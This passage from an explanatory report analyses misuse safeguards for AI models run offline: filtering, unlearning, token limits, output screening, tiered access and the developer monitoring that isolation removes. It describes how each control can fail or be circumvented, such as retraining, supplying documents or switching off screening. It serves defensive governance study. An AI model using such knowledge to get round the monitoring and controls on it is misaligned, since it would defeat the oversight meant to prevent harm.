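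Models that write out their reasoning add another difficulty, because the reasoning can reveal a fact that the answer omits. *R-TOFU* (2025) gives an example of a model whose chain of thought still contained the target information after unlearning. *REDaCT* (2026) sets a stricter goal, that the model neither state the information nor indirectly reconstruct it while reasoning.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who has the weights. Unlearning may be adequate for a model on an isolated machine where staff can only type questions, provided that the operators check its reasoning as well as its answers. It is a weak safeguard for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

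### Why filtering and isolation need each other

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if somebody supplies a document that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model with web access might find such a document by itself. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives this as a reason why changes to training alone can't guarantee safety.

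Filtering what a model knows makes more difference when the model is isolated. Suppose, in an invented example, that a harmful project depends on 100 published facts. An unfiltered model remembers 60 of them and a filtered model remembers 5. With web access, either model can get 90, including those it already remembers.

| | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| **With the web** | 90 facts | 90 facts |
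| **Without the web** | 60 facts | 5 facts |

Filtering alone removes no facts here, because the model looks up whatever it lacks. Isolation alone removes 30. The two together remove 85, because isolation keeps out the documents that would restore what filtering removed. In practice, filtering would help a connected model somewhat, since searches take time and a developer can watch for suspicious ones. The combination should still do more than the two separate effects added together.

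Filtering the training data works only if someone also controls what enters the machine. Operators often copy a technical library onto the machine before sealing it, and a single unchecked folder could restore the facts that the developer filtered out. They would need to filter the library as strictly as the developer filtered the training data. They could also use the library to control access to sensitive information. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could give trusted users a database of sensitive documents and withhold it from everyone else. An air-gapped site could keep that database on a drive in a locked cupboard.

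A user can also find a document at home and bring it in. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably point out that a person who can search for something doesn't need a model to search for her. But the model could still explain the document and help her when an experiment fails, although a filtered model would have less background knowledge to draw on.

O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it deals with a forbidden subject. The combination made models worse at using hazardous documents in the prompt, but it failed when testers both supplied the documents and retrained the model. An air gap alone does not prevent this retraining, but a site can prevent it by giving users a chat window and no access to the weights.

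### Working out what the filter removed

Filtering removes facts but not the ability to reason, so a strong enough model might reconstruct the missing facts from the harmless ones that remain, as Swanson did when he connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome.

How easily a model can work out what the filter removed should depend on the subject. If the filter removes experimental results, the model can't recover them by reasoning unless other documents imply them. If it removes descriptions of how software goes wrong, a model that understands programming may rediscover much of the material by reading and running code. Filtering therefore looks more promising for biology than for cyber-security, and for particular measurements than for general principles. Even in biology, though, a developer can't easily tell which harmless papers together imply a result that the filter removed.

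The hidden-city experiment in *Connecting the Dots* supports the objection that a model could work out knowledge withheld from it, but identifying Paris from thousands of distances is much simpler than reconstructing a body of laboratory knowledge. The unlearning studies don't settle the question either, because a fact that reappears in a model's reasoning after unlearning may never have been removed from its weights.

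A direct test would be to train a strong reasoning model on data with one subject filtered out, disconnect it from the network, and test it on that subject with larger and larger token budgets. If its score rose with the budget, the model would be working out at least some of what it had never read. No such experiment appears to have been published. The *Deep Ignorance* models could not answer this question, because they are small and had no training in long reasoning.

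A reply to the objection on the LessWrong page about the work of Roland and colleagues considers a model that derives something dangerous from reading a large amount of virology. According to the reply, the developer could monitor what the model reads and step in. The reply adds that making a model derive the knowledge is at least no worse than letting it learn the knowledge in training, and takes more computing. The developer can't monitor a model on a machine it can't see, but deriving the knowledge would still take more computing there, which suggests combining filtering with a limit on how long the model can reason.

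### Limits on tokens and attempts

An operator can cap the tokens in each answer, the total a person uses in a day, or the number of attempts at one task. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI while it runs, and lists token counting and rate limits among those whose technology is already in commercial use. In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests a minute and its highest standard tier allowed 4,000. Companies set such limits mainly for billing and capacity, so the limits are poorly matched to risk.

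Limits on computing can greatly reduce what a model achieves on long tasks, such as the cyber tasks on which AISI's agents got much further with more computing. A limit has to cover each person's total use, or someone could get around it by splitting a project across several conversations.

The main weakness of token limits is that a model needs very few tokens to recall a fact. If its weights contain a hazardous procedure, it can write the procedure out in a page or two, well within any limit that leaves the system useful. Token limits are therefore most effective against capabilities that depend on long reasoning, and filtering against stored facts.

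Token limits also burden honest users, since a proof or a difficult piece of software may need as many tokens as an attack. The limits also go out of date because newer models tend to do more with the same number of tokens, so operators need to retest them for each new model.

Hardware speed is the only limit that the owner of a private computer can't remove. A machine that writes 20 tokens a second produces about 1.7 million a day, so it would need about a month to write 50 million. That would slow down a hobbyist, but not an organisation with a room full of specialised chips.

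### Rules based on training compute

Several governments have used training compute to decide which models to regulate. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An American executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Ansari points out that neither rule mentions the computing a model uses while answering.

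Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this omission could undermine the whole approach. He offers a rule of thumb for converting extra inference compute into training compute, with both counted in powers of ten:

effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds, and a user then runs it with 10,000 (10⁴) times the usual inference compute. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, although the regulator would already have exempted it.

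The rule is only approximate. Ord draws on research estimating that a tenfold increase in inference compute has about the same effect as a three- to tenfold increase in training compute. He warns that with many methods, more inference eventually stops helping. The gains also vary by task, so the rule fits mathematics better than recall of obscure facts.

Ord sees a benefit too. If a model needs a lot of inference compute to perform well, stealing its weights is less valuable, because the thief still has to pay to run it. Downloading an open-weight model is less valuable for the same reason. This argument is persuasive for a thief who wants to serve millions of customers, but much less so for someone with one question. Ord's rough figures for a model at the level of GPT-4 are 10¹³ tokens of training data and 1,000 tokens per answer. Even an answer 10,000 times as long would have 10 million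 tokens, a millionth of the training data.

Regulators could try to count inference compute as well, but Ord thinks this would be much harder to enforce, because the same model would be above the threshold for some users and below it for others. Regulators would have to monitor how people use the model, which is even harder when it runs behind an air gap.

### Checking answers and choosing users

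Output screening uses a separate program, often a smaller AI model, to read each answer and block those that look dangerous. Many systems screen the question too. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offer some form of screening. In Amazon's trial of plans for unconventional weapons, there was no material uplift once the company had changed both the model's training and its content filter. This is some evidence that such measures work, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the filter.

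Ansari judged output screening against 12 kinds of adversary, defined by three skill levels and four roles, such as a user or the company running the model. He found it adequate against 2, partly adequate against 5 and inadequate against 5. Screening works best when the adversary is an ordinary user and the company wants it to work, and worst when the adversary controls the system.

A screening program will also make mistakes, and people will have to check the answers it flags. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, and the program flags 95% of dangerous answers and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million answers, it will flag 95 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, and miss 5 dangerous ones. At five minutes each, checking the flagged answers would take a person more than 800 hours. A sealed research site that produces 2,000 answers a day would have about 20 flagged answers to check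 each day, which would take less than two hours.

Human review is therefore more practical at a small isolated site than on a public chatbot. It works only if the system withholds each answer until the reviewer approves it, because users can remember what they have read. The reviewer also has to recognise the danger, and may need to be a specialist. If the model has found something new, as with the attack on seven-round AES, even specialists may need weeks to tell whether the result is real, let alone how much harm it could do.

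Tiered access gives the most capable systems only to people whom the developer or operator has vetted. This could preserve most of the benefits, because a vaccine laboratory can get help that the public cannot. Roland and colleagues observe that present schemes apply to whole models and whole accounts, so a user gets either everything or a weaker model. With removable modules, a virologist could use a model that knows virology but not nuclear physics.

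Vetting can confirm who someone is and where they work, but it is much worse at predicting what they will do. It also tends to select people with training and equipment, who would gain the most from a model if they did mean harm. These are reasons to log what vetted users do rather than refuse them access, because a scheme that refused advanced help to everyone with laboratory skills would lose most of its legitimate value.

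### What a developer loses when the machine goes offline

When a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards and suspend accounts. Ansari found that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. The developer can't do any of this when the model runs on a machine it can't reach, such as one at Los Alamos or in a private flat.

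Losing the developer's monitoring can cancel out part of the benefit of isolation. In the invented example of the adviser on a hazardous technical subject, 70% of the risk came from its answers. If monitoring had been preventing a fifth of the harm those answers would otherwise cause, losing it would raise the risk from answers by a quarter (from 80% to 100% of the unmonitored level). Isolation would then remove less than 10% of the system's total risk, instead of 27%.

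A responsible operator can take over monitoring from the developer. A weapons laboratory, for example, has guards, vetted staff and strong reasons to keep records, and it may have gone offline so that no outside company could read its questions. But its security staff see only their own site, while a developer with millions of users can notice the same suspicious pattern in a dozen places and probably knows more about how the model fails.

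Updates also take longer to reach isolated sites. A developer that finds a gap in its screening program can fix its own service within hours. A site that accepts new software once every three months would wait about six weeks on average for the same fix, and longer if the delivery has to pass a security inspection. Withdrawing a model is even harder, because the developer has to rely on the operator to delete it.

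The controls differ a great deal in how well they survive the move offline:

| Control | At a supervised air-gapped site | On a private offline computer |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, or deleting a module | Works if staff control which documents come in | Works until the owner supplies documents or retrains the model |
| Unlearning | Works better if users can't reach the weights | Weak, because the owner can retrain the model |
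| Token limits | The operator has to enforce them | Only the hardware limits the owner |
| Output screening | The operator has to run and update it | The owner can switch it off |
| Tiered access | The site decides who may use the model | Anyone with the computer can use the model |

Most of the controls in the middle column depend on the operator. Ansari found that none of his 20 mechanisms was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, so a developer that supplies a classified network largely has to trust its customer. Contracts and inspections might support that trust, but technical safeguards can't replace it if the customer administers them.

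A developer has the most control before the weights leave its premises. It can filter the training data, delete modules the customer doesn't need, and test the finished model with the techniques and documents the customer's staff are likely to have. If it leaves the virology module out of a model for a nuclear research site, it doesn't have to monitor that site for virology questions in the same way, although the staff could still bring in documents and retrain the model.
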